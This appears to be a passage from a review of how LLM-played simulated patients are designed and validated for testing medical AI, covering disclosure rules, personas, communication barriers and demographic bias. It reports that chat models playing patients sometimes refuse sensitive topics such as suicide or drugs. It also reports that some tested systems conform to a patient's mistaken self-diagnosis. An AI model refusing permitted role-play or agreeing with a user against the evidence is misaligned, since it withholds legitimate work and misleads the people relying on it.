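Some facts stay hidden because the patient does not want to share them. Mohta and colleagues designed a patient for psychiatrists in training whose hidden facts each have a condition for being revealed and a trust threshold. For example, the patient might reveal suicidal thoughts only if the trainee asks about his safety and has earned enough trust. Trust rises when the trainee is considerate, stays the same when the trainee is neutral, and falls when the trainee is dismissive.

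The software withholds locked facts from the model that writes the patient's replies, so the patient cannot reveal them under pressure. It also removes locked facts from the profile before another model updates the patient's memory of the conversation. Otherwise, a locked fact could enter the memory and then appear in a reply.

The project is unfinished and has no results yet. It is meant for training, and using the design to test medical AI would create a new source of error, because the software has to decide whether a remark was considerate. If it mistakes a brisk but proper question for a dismissive one, the patient stays silent and the medical AI loses coverage for a fact it asked about. The test would have to log the trust level and the locks at every turn so that the grader could distinguish a question that nobody asked from one that the patient refused to answer.

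In some fields, it is worth making the simulated patient's answers depend on how the system asks. A system fails at something important if it asks about suicide, alcohol or sexual history in a way that no real person would answer, and testers will miss this failure if the simulated patient always replies truthfully.

### Patients who raise things themselves

Patients also have their own things to raise in a consultation. Zhu and colleagues give each simulated patient an ordered agenda that can include questions to ask, history to mention, pictures to send, decisions to make and earlier statements to correct. Their 996 cases contain 6,025 agenda items, about six per patient. For 417 cases, they extracted the agenda from a real online consultation in China. For cases from medical journals, they adapted it from the most similar of those consultations, and for teaching cases, they took it from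 the instructions for patient actors.

Each item has a condition written in ordinary language, for example that the doctor has explained the diagnosis. The simulated patient first answers whatever the doctor has asked. It then raises the next unfinished item if that item's condition has been met, introducing at most one new topic per turn. A question stays open until the doctor has dealt with its substance, so a polite but evasive reply does not close it.

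In one published conversation, a 45-year-old man has a white patch on his tongue, and the system under test arranges a biopsy. When it asks whether there is anything else, he mentions that a dentist diagnosed leukoplakia, a patch that can turn cancerous, and prescribed an ointment. The system asks whether the dentist took a tissue sample. He then remembers that he has had a biopsy, and the findings he describes are typical of lichen planus, a chronic inflammation with a much lower risk of cancer. The system cancels its biopsy order, changes the diagnosis and rewrites the referral. A simulated patient that answered only specific questions might not have mentioned any of this, and the test would then not have shown how the system revises a plan.

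The role-play in the same conversation has limits, because the man recalls "saw-toothed epithelial ridges" and a "band-like lymphocytic infiltrate" without having a copy of the report. The CRAFT-MD rule on lay language would have prevented this, but it could also have removed the details that changed the diagnosis.

An agenda also weakens the test of how well the system asks questions. Near the end of the consultation, the simulated patient raises every agenda item that still applies, one per turn, even if the condition for raising it was never met. A system that did not ask about earlier treatment will usually be told about it anyway. This is sensible if the aim is to see how the system responds to the information, but it gives little evidence of whether the system would have found it by asking.

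*When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for nursing students in which the patient's questions develop during the conversation instead of being fixed beforehand by a written agenda. Eight model-driven components track things like how worried the patient is, how much it feels it understands and how much it wants to know. If a gap in its understanding remains and the moment is suitable, the patient uses its next turn to answer the nurse and then ask one question. It holds back during an emergency or when the nurse has just promised an explanation. If the nurse's answer is inadequate, the patient may follow up once before dropping the subject.

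Eight nursing experts rated 40 conversations between students and this patient. Average scores ranged from 4.0 to 4.6 out of 5. The questions' fit with the patient's needs scored highest, while their timing was among the lower scores. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, rated the patient's initiative 2.9, compared with the experts' 4.3. The study did not compare this patient with a simpler one, so it is unclear whether the eight components work better than a line in a prompt telling the patient to ask when worried.

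In a diagnostic test, the patient's own questions can reveal facts, and developers should count those that do as disclosures. If the woman with the embolism asks, "Could this be because I'm on the pill?", she has told the AI what medication she takes and pointed it to the right family of causes.

### Strict or lifelike?

Strict rules make the transcript easy to interpret. If the patient offers one symptom and then gives only what each question asks for, nearly every fact in the conversation is there because the system asked about it. The "If asked" part of an actor's script has the same advantage. Each lifelike addition relies on a guess about human behaviour and requires a language model to judge whether another condition has been met. Two systems of equal skill could then score differently because one happened to trigger a useful remark.

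However, Zhu and colleagues point out that the patient only answers questions in most diagnostic tests, whereas they classed the speaker as proactive in 88 percent of their real consultations. Patient actors also do more than answer. The 262 teaching cases in the collection yielded nearly nine agenda items each, more than the real consultations did. A system could therefore do very well with a strict patient by working through a checklist, without showing whether it can handle a worried patient's question or unexpected information late in the consultation.

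The strict patient is also unrealistic in ways that make her harder to interview than many real people and easier than some others. She never volunteers the flight, as many people would, but she always admits to taking the pill when asked, whereas a real patient might be embarrassed or not think of it as a medicine. Nobody can say in advance which difference matters more in a given set of cases, so a score from strict patients isn't a safe lower bound on performance with real ones.

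The strict patient is still better for comparing how well systems ask questions, provided that it gives some information in response to open questions. It cannot support claims about whole consultations, which need patients who volunteer information, hold some back and ask questions of their own. Developers can get some of the benefits of both approaches by running the same cases under a strict rule and a staged rule. If the systems rank the same under both, the choice of rule hardly matters for that comparison. If the ranking changes, developers can tell from the transcripts which systems depend on talkative patients, as long as they have recorded what each patient volunteered separately from what the system asked for.

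## Questions the vignette does not answer

Disclosure rules cover only the facts in the case file, but a competent interviewer soon asks about something the file omits, such as leg swelling in the woman with the embolism.

Gaps in a vignette are hard to avoid because a vignette's writer chooses facts that lead to the answer and adds a few that exclude the main alternatives. An interviewer does not know the answer, so they also have to ask about diseases the patient does not have. More detailed cases still leave gaps. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built at Microsoft from 304 long case discussions in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In pilot studies, a significant share of the requests from doctors and models were for details missing from the published cases. In psychiatry, *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) draws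 its patients' symptoms from a database of 84. The average patient has six, so a typical profile omits most of the symptoms a psychiatrist could ask about.

The simulated patient has to respond even when the vignette doesn't contain the answer. If the medical AI asks the woman whether her legs are painful or swollen, she could say no or say that she doesn't know. The model playing her could also invent a plausible detail, such as a calf that has ached since the flight. Or a separate component with access to the diagnosis could supply an answer that fits it.

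### What developers tell the patient to say

*MedEasy* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system for medical students in which the patient mostly denies whatever the case does not mention. The system's prompt suggests replies such as "No", "It's normal" or "I didn't really notice". The same prompt forbids the patient to add any details, but a "no" adds one. For example, if a woman's file has no information about her legs, answering "no" to a question about leg problems tells the student that her legs are healthy.

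Denial can also hide software errors. In MedEasy, one model sorts each question into one or more of 31 categories, and another answers from the matching part of the case. If the first model picks the wrong category, the patient may deny something that is in the record. In an early version, a patient told a student they did not have high blood pressure, but the written history later listed it, though a wrong category may not have been the cause. Another student's comments suggested that when a question went unanswered, learners could not tell whether they had phrased it badly, the software had misunderstood it, or the case had nothing on the subject.

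Gong and colleagues tell their simulated patient to express uncertainty instead of making assumptions. This keeps false evidence out of the conversation, but the question about the woman's legs would still use up one of the ten turns given to the system under test. Although the question is sensible, it could also lower the system's relevance score, which depends on how closely its questions match the items in the case file.

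In TeleMedBench, Zhu and colleagues also treat facts missing from the vignette as unknown to the patient, with one exception. If it would be clearly implausible for the patient not to know the answer, the patient may add a minimal detail that fits the case and that a patient could notice. The woman could say she was sitting at her desk if asked what she was doing when the breathlessness began. She could not make up a test result, the contents of an image or a visit to a doctor.

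The exception makes the conversation more natural and does little harm for details like the desk. But it also covers leg swelling, because people know whether their legs are swollen. The model then has to choose yes or no during the conversation, and its choice could decide the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues' check of factual accuracy leaves out unrecorded information, so it does not show how well the exception works.

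### Is a denial unfaithful to the case?

Shin and colleagues use one model to match each question to a single item in the patient's profile and a second to write a reply from that item alone. If nothing matches, the patient may say they are not sure or have not noticed, ask what the doctor means, or say what they do know and stop. Under the prompt, the patient must also not confirm a specific detail the doctor has named unless the item contains it. This rule matters because many unscripted questions are leading, such as "Your left leg is swollen, isn't it?"

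Three clinical psychologists rated how faithfully the patients in 46 conversations kept to their profiles. Two gave average scores of 4.87 and 4.75 out of 5, and the third gave 3.93. Only the third counted it as a violation when a patient denied a symptom that the profile did not mention. The scoring guide allowed both readings because it did not mention denials. It treated stating or confirming clinical information from outside the profile as a violation and expressing uncertainty as acceptable. The third psychologist was also the most experienced, with at least seven years of practice, while the others had at most three. The combined score of 4.72 hardly reflects the third psychologist's stricter reading because it uses the majority rating for each conversation.

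If the guide is taken literally, the dissenter is right, because "no" is clinical information that the profile does not contain. Shin and colleagues kept the denials anyway, on the grounds that they cannot make the recorded diagnosis wrong. Each of their profiles meets all the official criteria for its disorder, including the required symptoms, enough of the others, and their duration. Major depression, for example, requires at least five of nine listed symptoms. A patient whose profile has six can deny the other three and still meet the criteria, though those denials can rule out other disorders.

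This is a good argument as long as the first model matches questions to the profile correctly. If it fails to connect a question about sleep with the insomnia in the profile, the patient may deny a symptom they have, and the count could fall below five. The patient's wording may also matter, because one of the benchmark's scores gives the system credit for required symptoms that the patient has confirmed or denied. "I haven't noticed that" could therefore earn credit where "I'm not sure" would not.

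Outside psychiatry, the argument works only for conditions that doctors define by their symptoms. Migraine and irritable bowel syndrome are largely defined this way, so if a case file meets all the criteria, denying other symptoms should not undermine the diagnosis. A pulmonary embolism, however, is defined by a clot in the artery, and symptoms only make a clot more or less likely. If the woman denies a symptom that often accompanies embolism, a system that reasons correctly has to lower its estimate of the chance that she has one, even though the recorded diagnosis has not changed. The same is true of pneumonia, heart attacks and most cancers.

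Letting the system order a scan reduces the damage, because the scan will show the clot whatever the woman says about her legs. But her denial may lead the system not to order one.

### What a denial does to the diagnosis

Suppose the system has asked the woman several questions and estimates a 50 percent probability of an embolism. It then asks about leg swelling. The table gives invented figures for 200 patients like her, half of whom have an embolism.

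| Answer about leg swelling | Patients with embolism | Patients without embolism | Probability of embolism after this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| No | 40 | 80 | 33% |

A denial is half as common among patients with an embolism as among the others, so its likelihood ratio is 40/80, or 0.5. Multiplying the odds of an embolism before the denial by this ratio gives the odds after it. Here the odds start at 1 to 1 and fall to 0.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.5/1.5, or 33 percent. "I don't know" leaves the probability at 50 percent if patients with and without an embolism are equally likely to say it.

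With real patients, asking about the legs is worthwhile. Among the 100 patients with an embolism, 60 would give an answer that raises the estimated probability of embolism to 75 percent, and 40 would give one that lowers it to 33 percent, for an average of 58 percent. But a simulated patient that denies everything outside its case file lowers the estimate to 33 percent every time. A system that never asks about the legs stays at 50 percent, so it is more likely to name the right disease than one that asks.

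More thorough questioning makes this worse. If the woman also denies a recent operation, and that denial is independent of the earlier one and has the same likelihood ratio, the estimate falls to 20 percent.

Denials can also help a system. If it asks about a blow to the chest, a "no" makes a broken rib less likely and an embolism more likely. Blanket denial therefore tends to steer the system towards the recorded diagnosis when it asks about a rival disease, and away from it when it asks about the disease itself. The effect depends on what each system asks, so blanket denial can distort comparisons between systems as well as their absolute scores.

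The CRAFT-MD prompt bans new symptoms but gives no instruction for questions that the vignette does not cover. The dermatologists who read the sample of conversations reported that the simulated patient sometimes said the information was unavailable and sometimes denied the symptom. Two systems could therefore ask the woman the same question and arrive at estimates of 50 and 33 percent. Johri and colleagues acknowledge that replies beyond the vignette were sometimes unreliable and that this may have led them to underestimate the models' accuracy. The embolism example shows how that could happen, but denials of symptoms of rival diseases would have raised the scores.

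Even if the patient admits that information is missing, a later step can turn the gap into a denial. In one experiment, Johri and colleagues had a model condense the patient's replies into a single paragraph before the system made its diagnosis. The prompt for this step included a worked example that contained this mistake. The patient says there is no mention of a family history of skin conditions, but the summary states that there is no family history.

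### Answers from a model that knows the diagnosis

Admitting that information is missing can also hint to the doctor or AI that they have departed from the original case, and discourage reasonable alternative approaches. Nori and colleagues noticed this in pilot studies of their test, in which a model called the Gatekeeper takes the place of both the patient and the medical record. The Gatekeeper has the complete case, including the diagnosis, and releases history, examination findings and test results on request, in clinical language. At first it answered "Not Available" to any request that the case did not cover.

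A simulated patient's "I don't know" can give the same hint. Few people are unsure whether one of their legs is swollen, so a system could learn to read the reply as a sign that the case doesn't mention the symptom. In the embolism example, the estimate stays at 50 percent only if the system interprets the answer literally. The general-practice test by Chen and colleagues could have the same problem, because it reports unrecorded test results as unavailable.

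Nori and colleagues changed the Gatekeeper so that it makes up realistic findings consistent with the rest of the case, without indicating that they are made up. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, both real and invented, for clues to the diagnosis, results that nobody had ordered, and other inappropriate content. They flagged eight and, after discussing them, judged that none revealed the diagnosis.

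This is reassuring about obvious leaks, but it does not show whether the invented findings vary as much as real patients' findings do. A model that knows the woman has an embolism might give her a swollen calf every time, because textbook cases often have one. With the hypothetical figures above, the answers of all 100 patients with an embolism would then raise the estimate to 75 percent, when only 60 of them should. The test would reward the question about legs too much, whereas blanket denial penalises it.

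A developer can avoid both errors by deciding the answers before the test. For each question the vignette leaves open, the developer can draw a yes or no at random, using probabilities from studies of real patients with the disease, and have a clinician check that the result fits the case. The answer is then added to the case file so that every system gets the same one.

### Which policy for which test

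When a test measures diagnostic accuracy, it is best for the simulated patient to give an answer that takes the diagnosis into account, preferably one the developer has checked and stored in advance. Under the other policies, the patient either withholds evidence that a good question should produce or may give evidence against the correct diagnosis.

Having the simulated patient answer "I don't know" is adequate for a test that measures only which facts in the case file a system draws out. This answer is easy to implement and adds no false evidence. In such a test, the grader should ignore questions the vignette does not answer instead of marking them as irrelevant, and the developer should allow enough turns for the system to ask a few of them and still draw out the facts in the file.

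Having the patient deny any symptom the vignette doesn't mention suits psychiatric cases like those of Shin and colleagues, and other cases in which the file meets every criterion for a condition defined by its symptoms. It is also tolerable in teaching if an instructor can explain afterwards which answers the case did not support. For tests of whole consultations, letting the patient invent details within limits, as Zhu and colleagues do, is a reasonable compromise, because a patient who can't say what they did yesterday would disrupt the conversation. The developer should still decide the answers to diagnostically important questions beforehand.

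Pilot interviews can show which questions the vignette leaves unanswered. If several systems ask the simulated patient about her legs, for example, a clinician can add the answer to the vignette. New systems will ask new questions, so the test still needs a policy for any that the vignette doesn't cover. It should also flag each of these questions in the transcript so that developers can check whether a wrong diagnosis followed from an answer that was not in the vignette.

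## Staying in character and varying the patient

A simulated patient with a sound case file and sensible disclosure rules can still talk like a doctor or start giving the doctor advice. Developers add instructions to try to prevent this. Many also want their patients to vary as people do, so they give the model a persona, which describes how the patient talks and behaves and is separate from the clinical facts.

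### Why an assistant makes a poor patient

In training, a chat model first learns to continue text of every kind, including people's accounts of their own illnesses. It then learns from examples and ratings to behave as an assistant that is knowledgeable, thorough, agreeable and careful with dangerous subjects. Few of these qualities suit the role of a patient. The woman with the embolism doesn't know the word "pleuritic", has no advice to offer, and may be vague about when her symptoms began.

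The chat format adds to the problem. It labels each message "user" or "assistant", and in training the user mostly asks for help and the assistant gives it. A model playing a patient usually replies as the assistant, so it has to ask for help in the role where it learned to give it.

The easiest break in character to notice is a patient's use of medical vocabulary. Researchers usually instruct the model to use lay language, and the CRAFT-MD patients mostly did. The structured profiles of Mohammadi and colleagues also made clinician-like speech rare. The problem seems controllable, although neither result shows how much the instruction achieved by itself.

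Hints at the diagnosis are harder to stop. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that tells the model playing the patient that it does not know its diagnosis, should express uncertainty if asked, and must never use the disease's name or a clinical synonym. According to the paper, this model never receives the diagnosis. But the published prompt has a blank for the disease's name in the rule against using it, so the model apparently does see the name. It would be safer to leave the name out and have a separate program search each reply for it. VeriSim also has a second step that is given the diagnosis and checks replies for leaks.

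Even if the simulated patient never names the disease, it may still hint at it, because a current model can often work out the diagnosis from the case file. Given the woman's ten facts, it would probably suspect a clot and might bring up the flight and the pill too readily. Disclosure rules reduce this problem more than banning the word "embolism" does.

Chat models also tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, partly because people give agreeable answers better ratings. If the system under test asks, "So this came on gradually?", the woman should answer that it was sudden. A simulated patient that says yes has contradicted its file and given the system a false clue. Shin and colleagues forbid their patients to confirm a detail that the profile doesn't contain. The prompt also needs to tell the patient to correct any suggestion that the file contradicts. Shin's patients scored well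 for faithfulness overall, but that rating covered every kind of reply, so it is only weak evidence of how they handle leading questions.

A simulated patient may slip into giving medical advice, such as explaining what breathlessness can mean or recommending a visit to the doctor. Instructions to stay in character help, and so do length limits, because a short answer has little room for advice. VeriSim's prompt limits replies to 50 words and bans any reference to being an AI or to the simulation. In *Large Language Model–Powered AI-Assisted Simulated Patient for Nursing Education*, four members of the development team judged whether each reply kept to the patient's perspective or took on the role of a nurse, physician or general assistant, and separately whether it leaked a diagnosis or other information that the patient would not have. It makes sense to score the two separately, because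 a reply such as "my sister's a nurse and she thinks it's a clot" stays in character but still reveals the diagnosis.

Finally, a model may refuse to talk about suicide, drugs or sex, or break off to recommend a helpline. Developers can state in the prompt that the consultation is a fictional test, and write the sensitive fact into the case file so that the model has something to report. There is little evidence on how well this works. Refusals are also easy to miss if the persona is reticent. If a patient never admits to drinking, the interviewer may have been tactless, or the model may have avoided the subject. Running the same case with a completely open persona would show which, since that patient should disclose the fact when first asked.

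### A check outside the prompt

Mansouri and colleagues measured how much a separate check improves on the patient's own instructions in limiting invented facts, but they did not measure this for the slips above. Their patients are unusually prone to inventing things because the prompt also tells them to be forgetful, frightened or evasive. For example, a patient told to seem confused may add leg pain that isn't in its record.

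VeriSim checks each of the simulated patient's replies before the system under test sees it. A model splits the reply into separate medical claims. The software looks up each claim in a database that holds the patient's record and several thousand common medical concepts, with everyday synonyms. The model then compares the claims with the matches and the full record. For a patient who takes metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, "I take my blood pressure pill" passes and "I take my diabetes pill" fails. VeriSim sends a failed reply back to be rewritten, with an explanation of why it failed, up to twice. If the rewrites also fail, the patient says it isn't sure and asks for another question.

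Mansouri and colleagues found that simulated patients invented symptoms at a rate of 24.2 percent without any check. A check that used only a prompt lowered the rate to 17.8 percent, and the full version, which also used the database, lowered it to 6.7 percent. Realism ratings barely changed, from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5. The patients ran on Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, and a current model would probably invent less. Mohammadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra rarely invented symptoms, although they had not told it to be confused.

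### The same facts in a different manner

If the case file stays the same and only the patient's manner changes, a tester can attribute a change in the diagnosis to the manner. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) applies this method to 200 medical cases, each with an opening message, a private list of facts and separate material for scoring. In 25 of the cases, the speaker is a caregiver instead of the patient. Each case is run with five personas, which differ in traits such as trust, patience, privacy preferences and willingness to volunteer information, and once in a neutral version, for a total of 1,200 conversations per system tested. The neutral version provides a baseline for each case, so testers can separate the effect of a persona from the difficulty of the case.

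Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PatientSim*, define personas along four axes:

| Axis | Settings |
|---|---|
| Personality | Neutral, impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive, verbose |
| Language proficiency | Basic, intermediate, advanced |
| Recall of medical history | High, low |
| Cognitive state | Normal, highly confused |

The first three axes give 36 combinations. High confusion would mask the other traits, so it appears only in a 37th persona, which has a neutral personality, intermediate language and high recall. The researchers rejected the Big Five, psychology's standard set of broad personality traits, because those traits affect a consultation only indirectly, whereas a doctor notices distrust or impatience within a few sentences.

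The patients' clinical details come from 170 hospital records with 24 items each. The records cover only five conditions, including heart attack, pneumonia and stroke. The researchers chose the five because a doctor can tell them apart by conversation alone.

Four clinicians held 108 conversations with these patients and rated their quality at an average of 3.89 out of 4. But they had read each persona's description before rating it, so the score shows that the behaviour was recognisable to someone who knew what to look for. Asking them to guess the persona from the conversation would have been a harder test. A persona can also be consistent but unrealistic, as when an impatient patient complains about the wait in every reply. The clinicians were also asked whether the patient communicated like a real emergency patient, which offers some protection against such caricature.

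A patient's personality and language can vary without changing the facts she gives, at least in principle. An impatient version of the woman with the embolism says "Yesterday, I already told the nurse", where a neutral version says "Yesterday". Varying her recall, however, can remove facts. If a poor memory makes her forget her mother's leg clot, the system under test can't learn about it from her, however well it asks. Developers should record which facts a persona can't provide and exclude them when they calculate coverage.

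### Graded noise

VeriSim, by Mansouri and colleagues, varies six barriers to communication in its simulated patients: poor memory, limited health literacy, emotional distress, a rambling style, reluctance to discuss stigmatised subjects, and fixed beliefs about the illness. Each has five levels. On the memory scale, a patient at level 0 gives exact dates and times, one at level 2 says "maybe a few weeks ago", and one at level 4 can't put events in order.

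The study used 300 cases from a synthetic collection and from emergency department records. Each patient had two barriers, at levels between 1 and 3. Seven open models from 2023 and 2024 interviewed the patients and gave a diagnosis in their own words. Compared with level 0 patients, the four large models lost between 15.3 and 16.6 percentage points of accuracy, and the three small ones lost between 21.6 and 24.5. The best model, Qwen-2.5-72B, fell from 84.5 to 69.2 percent, and the weakest, Mistral-7B, fell from 58.0 to 33.5 percent. Conversations became 34 to 55 percent longer. Extra training on medical text did little or nothing to reduce the loss of accuracy.

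These results compare level 0 with a mixture of levels 1 to 3, so they show the total cost of noise and not the cost of each step up the scale. Another experiment, with Qwen-2.5-72B alone, varied the number of barriers:

| Barriers per patient | Diagnostic accuracy | Increase in conversation length | Realism (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | – | – |
| One | 74.8% | 19% | 4.18 |
| Two | 69.2% | 34.5% | 4.05 |
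| Three | 66.5% | 52% | 3.71 |

The first barrier lowered scores the most. Adding a third lowered them by less than three more points and made the patients noticeably less believable, since three difficulties have to fit into a 50-word reply.

These losses depend heavily on the level 0 patient, who describes symptoms better than almost any real patient. The level 0 instructions require correct medical terminology ("epigastric pain" instead of "stomach ache"), precise dates and no emotion. CRAFT-MD's lay-language rule would have prevented much of this. Part of the 15-point loss therefore reflects the difference between an ordinary patient and an unrealistically precise one.

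Some of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable, because a human doctor who can't find out when a pain began will also diagnose less accurately. Measuring how much of the loss a better interviewer could recover would require having clinicians interview the same patients.

The facts did not stay entirely fixed either. Mansouri and colleagues raised both barriers together and compared each reply with the patient's record. The share of faithful replies fell from 99.6 percent at level 0 to 95.1 percent at level 1, 94.0 percent at level 2 and 93.3 percent at level 3. Even these figures rely on a generous definition of faithfulness. In one example, a patient whose chest pain began three days ago wonders whether it was last week or the week before. The verifier counts this as faithful because the symptom is the same, but a doctor would treat the duration as a separate fact. In the embolism case, breathlessness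 "for a few weeks" would point towards heart failure or anaemia instead.

Rambling can also introduce new facts. The researchers attribute 43.6 percent of the failed diagnoses to distracting replies, and give the example of a pneumonia patient who talks about a recent family trip, which leads the system to look for infections caught abroad. That is a reasonable response to a feverish patient who has been travelling. VeriSim's check ignores anything it classifies as non-medical, so it may well miss an invented trip. In another published conversation, a frightened young man with early HIV infection opens by complaining of a terrible headache. The system asks about the headache and eventually diagnoses glandular fever. The symptoms listed with the case do not include a headache. The list may be abridged, but if it is complete, the check missed an invented symptom and the system was partly following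 a false clue.

### Personas drawn from real conversations

VeriSim's barriers come from the medical literature. *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) instead started from 2,053 real conversations between patients and chatbots, and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. Most of the researchers work at the health company Verily.

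Their simulator models four layers separately: clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style. In the embolism case, the clinical content would be the ten facts. The woman might be frightened, keep asking whether she needs to go to hospital, and write in short messages without punctuation. A developer could make her calm without changing her questions or writing style. PatientSim's personality axis makes this harder, because "overanxious" sets both a feeling and behaviour.

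Matos and colleagues asked 15 people to tell simulated conversations from real ones. The participants were right 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing if both kinds were equally common. This is good evidence that a single simulated conversation can pass for real. A conversation using a persona based on a researcher's idea of a difficult patient might not. The result does not show that the simulated patients kept to their facts, or that as a group they vary as much as real patients do.

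The researchers then used the simulator to test triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Four language models assessed the urgency of 1,164 cases that clinicians had graded, with five personas playing the patients. Matos and colleagues found that a patient's communication style can significantly alter the triage outcome. How soon someone with a given illness needs care should not depend on how fluently they write, so such a shift counts against the chatbot if the persona still gave it the facts it needed. Errors in either direction can be serious. A woman with an embolism may stay at home because she sounded relaxed about her symptoms, or an anxious person with a strained muscle may spend the night in an emergency department.

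The researchers warn that chatbots designed for idealised patients could widen health disparities. The finding makes this plausible, but establishing it would also require knowing which groups of people use the styles that the chatbots misjudge.

### Patients who describe their illness in plain words

Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, traced how patients' wording affected a chatbot's recommendations. The chatbot takes a patient's history and recommends an antidepressant. They ran 500 conversations with simulated patients whose medical facts came from All of Us, a large American collection of health records. The patients also differed in health literacy, the ability to understand and use health information, and in whether they were cooperative, distracted or adversarial.

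Every fact in a patient's file has a number. When the chatbot asks a question, the model playing the patient picks the relevant facts, rewords them to suit the patient's literacy and then writes its reply. For example, "individual psychotherapy" becomes "talked to someone". The model marks which phrase stands for which fact, and the program removes the marks before the chatbot reads the reply. The researchers can therefore compare what the patient meant with what the chatbot understood.

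The chatbot's first choice of medical concept was correct 47.6 percent of the time with patients of limited health literacy and 81.9 percent with proficient patients, and accuracy rose steadily with literacy between those levels. Its antidepressant recommendations were also less accurate for the less literate patients. Invented facts can't explain much of these differences, because the simulated patients expressed 96.6 percent of 8,210 medical concepts accurately.

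The rewording explains part of the gap. "Talked to someone" could mean a therapist, a priest or a friend, and a listener would have to ask which. The result therefore partly reflects whether the chatbot follows up on a vague answer, which is fair to expect of it. But the size of the gap also depends on how vague the model makes its patients. A real patient who has never heard the term "antidepressant" may still read the name of their tablets off the box. Shawon and colleagues also found that raters agreed less about the patients' literacy levels than about their behaviour, so the levels may not be very distinct.

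### Patients who have made up their minds

Some patients arrive with a diagnosis of their own. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, built a simulated patient that holds on to a mistaken belief about its illness. They used 1,273 licensing-exam questions with four answer options. For each question, a language model picked the wrong option that would make the most plausible self-diagnosis. The patient then described its case in a way that favoured this option, mentioning the facts against it but playing them down. After three rounds of conversation, the system under test chose one of the four options.

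| System under test | Accuracy with neutral patient | Accuracy with biased patient | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

The stronger models did much better, which is encouraging because all six are now old. The weakest did no better than guessing. Its answers apparently followed the patient's opinion, because of the same tendency to agree that makes a simulated patient say yes to a leading question.

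Zuo and colleagues also report that in every model more than a third of the errors matched the patient's preferred diagnosis, and they take this as a sign of conformity. But there are only three wrong options, so a model that erred at random would pick the patient's favourite a third of the time, and the researchers had deliberately chosen the most tempting one. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of conformity.

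Telling the systems to watch for bias, to consider every medical aspect, or to separate facts from opinions helped little and inconsistently. Accuracy rose by roughly 10 to 39 points in most models when a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis. The researchers attribute the gain to separating the conversation from the diagnosis. But o1-mini may have been better at diagnosis than most of the models it replaced, and this comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

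The patient presents the whole case at the start, including test results, so the study tests whether models resist a misleading story rather than how well they interview. Having all the facts at the start probably explains why the models' accuracy with the neutral patient was within six points of their score on the written questions. GPT-4 lost 19 points in CRAFT-MD, where it had to ask for the facts. The researchers describe the biased patient as a deliberately strong case that does not represent the full range of real bias.

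In this test the patient's theory is always wrong, so a system that ignored every patient's opinion would do very well. Real patients are often right, especially about an illness they have had before. A fairer test would include some patients who insist on the correct diagnosis, and would score those cases separately because the patient gives the answer away.

### Do personas reproduce stereotypes?

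Developers can also define a persona by demographic details such as age, sex, ethnicity, education or sexual orientation. The objection is that the model then has to fill in how such a person lives and talks, and will draw on stereotypes.

*AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an audit, posted as a preprint on medRxiv in September 2026, that supports the objection. The researchers had a model write and play patients in screening interviews for PrEP, medication that prevents HIV infection. They varied six demographic factors in 216 combinations and ran 4,320 conversations with fixed questions. Anal sex appeared in the cases of all the gay men, 83 percent of the bisexual men and 3 percent of the heterosexual men. Together, the six factors explained 32 percent of the variation in the patients' overall sexual risk.

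Some association between these factors and sexual behaviour is realistic, but a near-certain one is a problem. If every gay patient has the risk factor and almost no heterosexual patient does, a trainee or a chatbot can infer the answer from the patient's identity without asking. A test of medical AI would then reward a shortcut that a good interviewer should avoid.

The audit also examined the written case separately from the live role-play. The model wrote women as heavier drinkers than men but played them as lighter ones, so the two biases cancelled out and a check of the finished conversations would have missed both. Demographics predicted 5 of the model's 9 improvised answers when it worked from cases it had written for each identity, and 2 when it worked from control cases. Fixing the case file in advance seems to remove some of the bias, but stereotypes can still enter through answers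 to unscripted questions. The study covers a single medical scenario, which may not be typical because it involves sexual behaviour, a subject on which stereotypes are particularly strong.

Developers can't solve this by leaving out demographics, because they affect how the systems under test respond. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three recent models the same neurological symptoms, including persistent headache and blurred vision, and changed only the patient's stated age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 96.7 percent of young men to the emergency room but only 6.7 percent of young women of the same age. The figures were 66.7 and 6.7 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3 and 0 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference disappeared at age 65. The models tended to diagnose the young women with a pressure disorder that is most common in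 women of childbearing age, but kept a brain tumour or similar growth as a possible diagnosis for the young men.

Wong could attribute the difference to the models because the description of the symptoms never changed. This is harder with a simulated patient. If it plays a woman as more anxious or less precise than a man with the same case file, and the system sends her home, either model could be the cause. A tester who wants to measure demographic bias should therefore keep the patient's words identical and change only the label. Whole conversations are still useful for finding out whether the system questions the two patients differently, but the tester has to compare what each patient said before attributing a difference to the system.

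Designers try to limit stereotyping mainly by defining personas in terms of behaviour. None of PatientSim's four axes is a demographic category, and PersonaChatBench changes how a patient communicates without changing their background or history. This removes the most direct source of stereotypes, but a model can caricature a patient with "basic English" as easily as one of a particular nationality.

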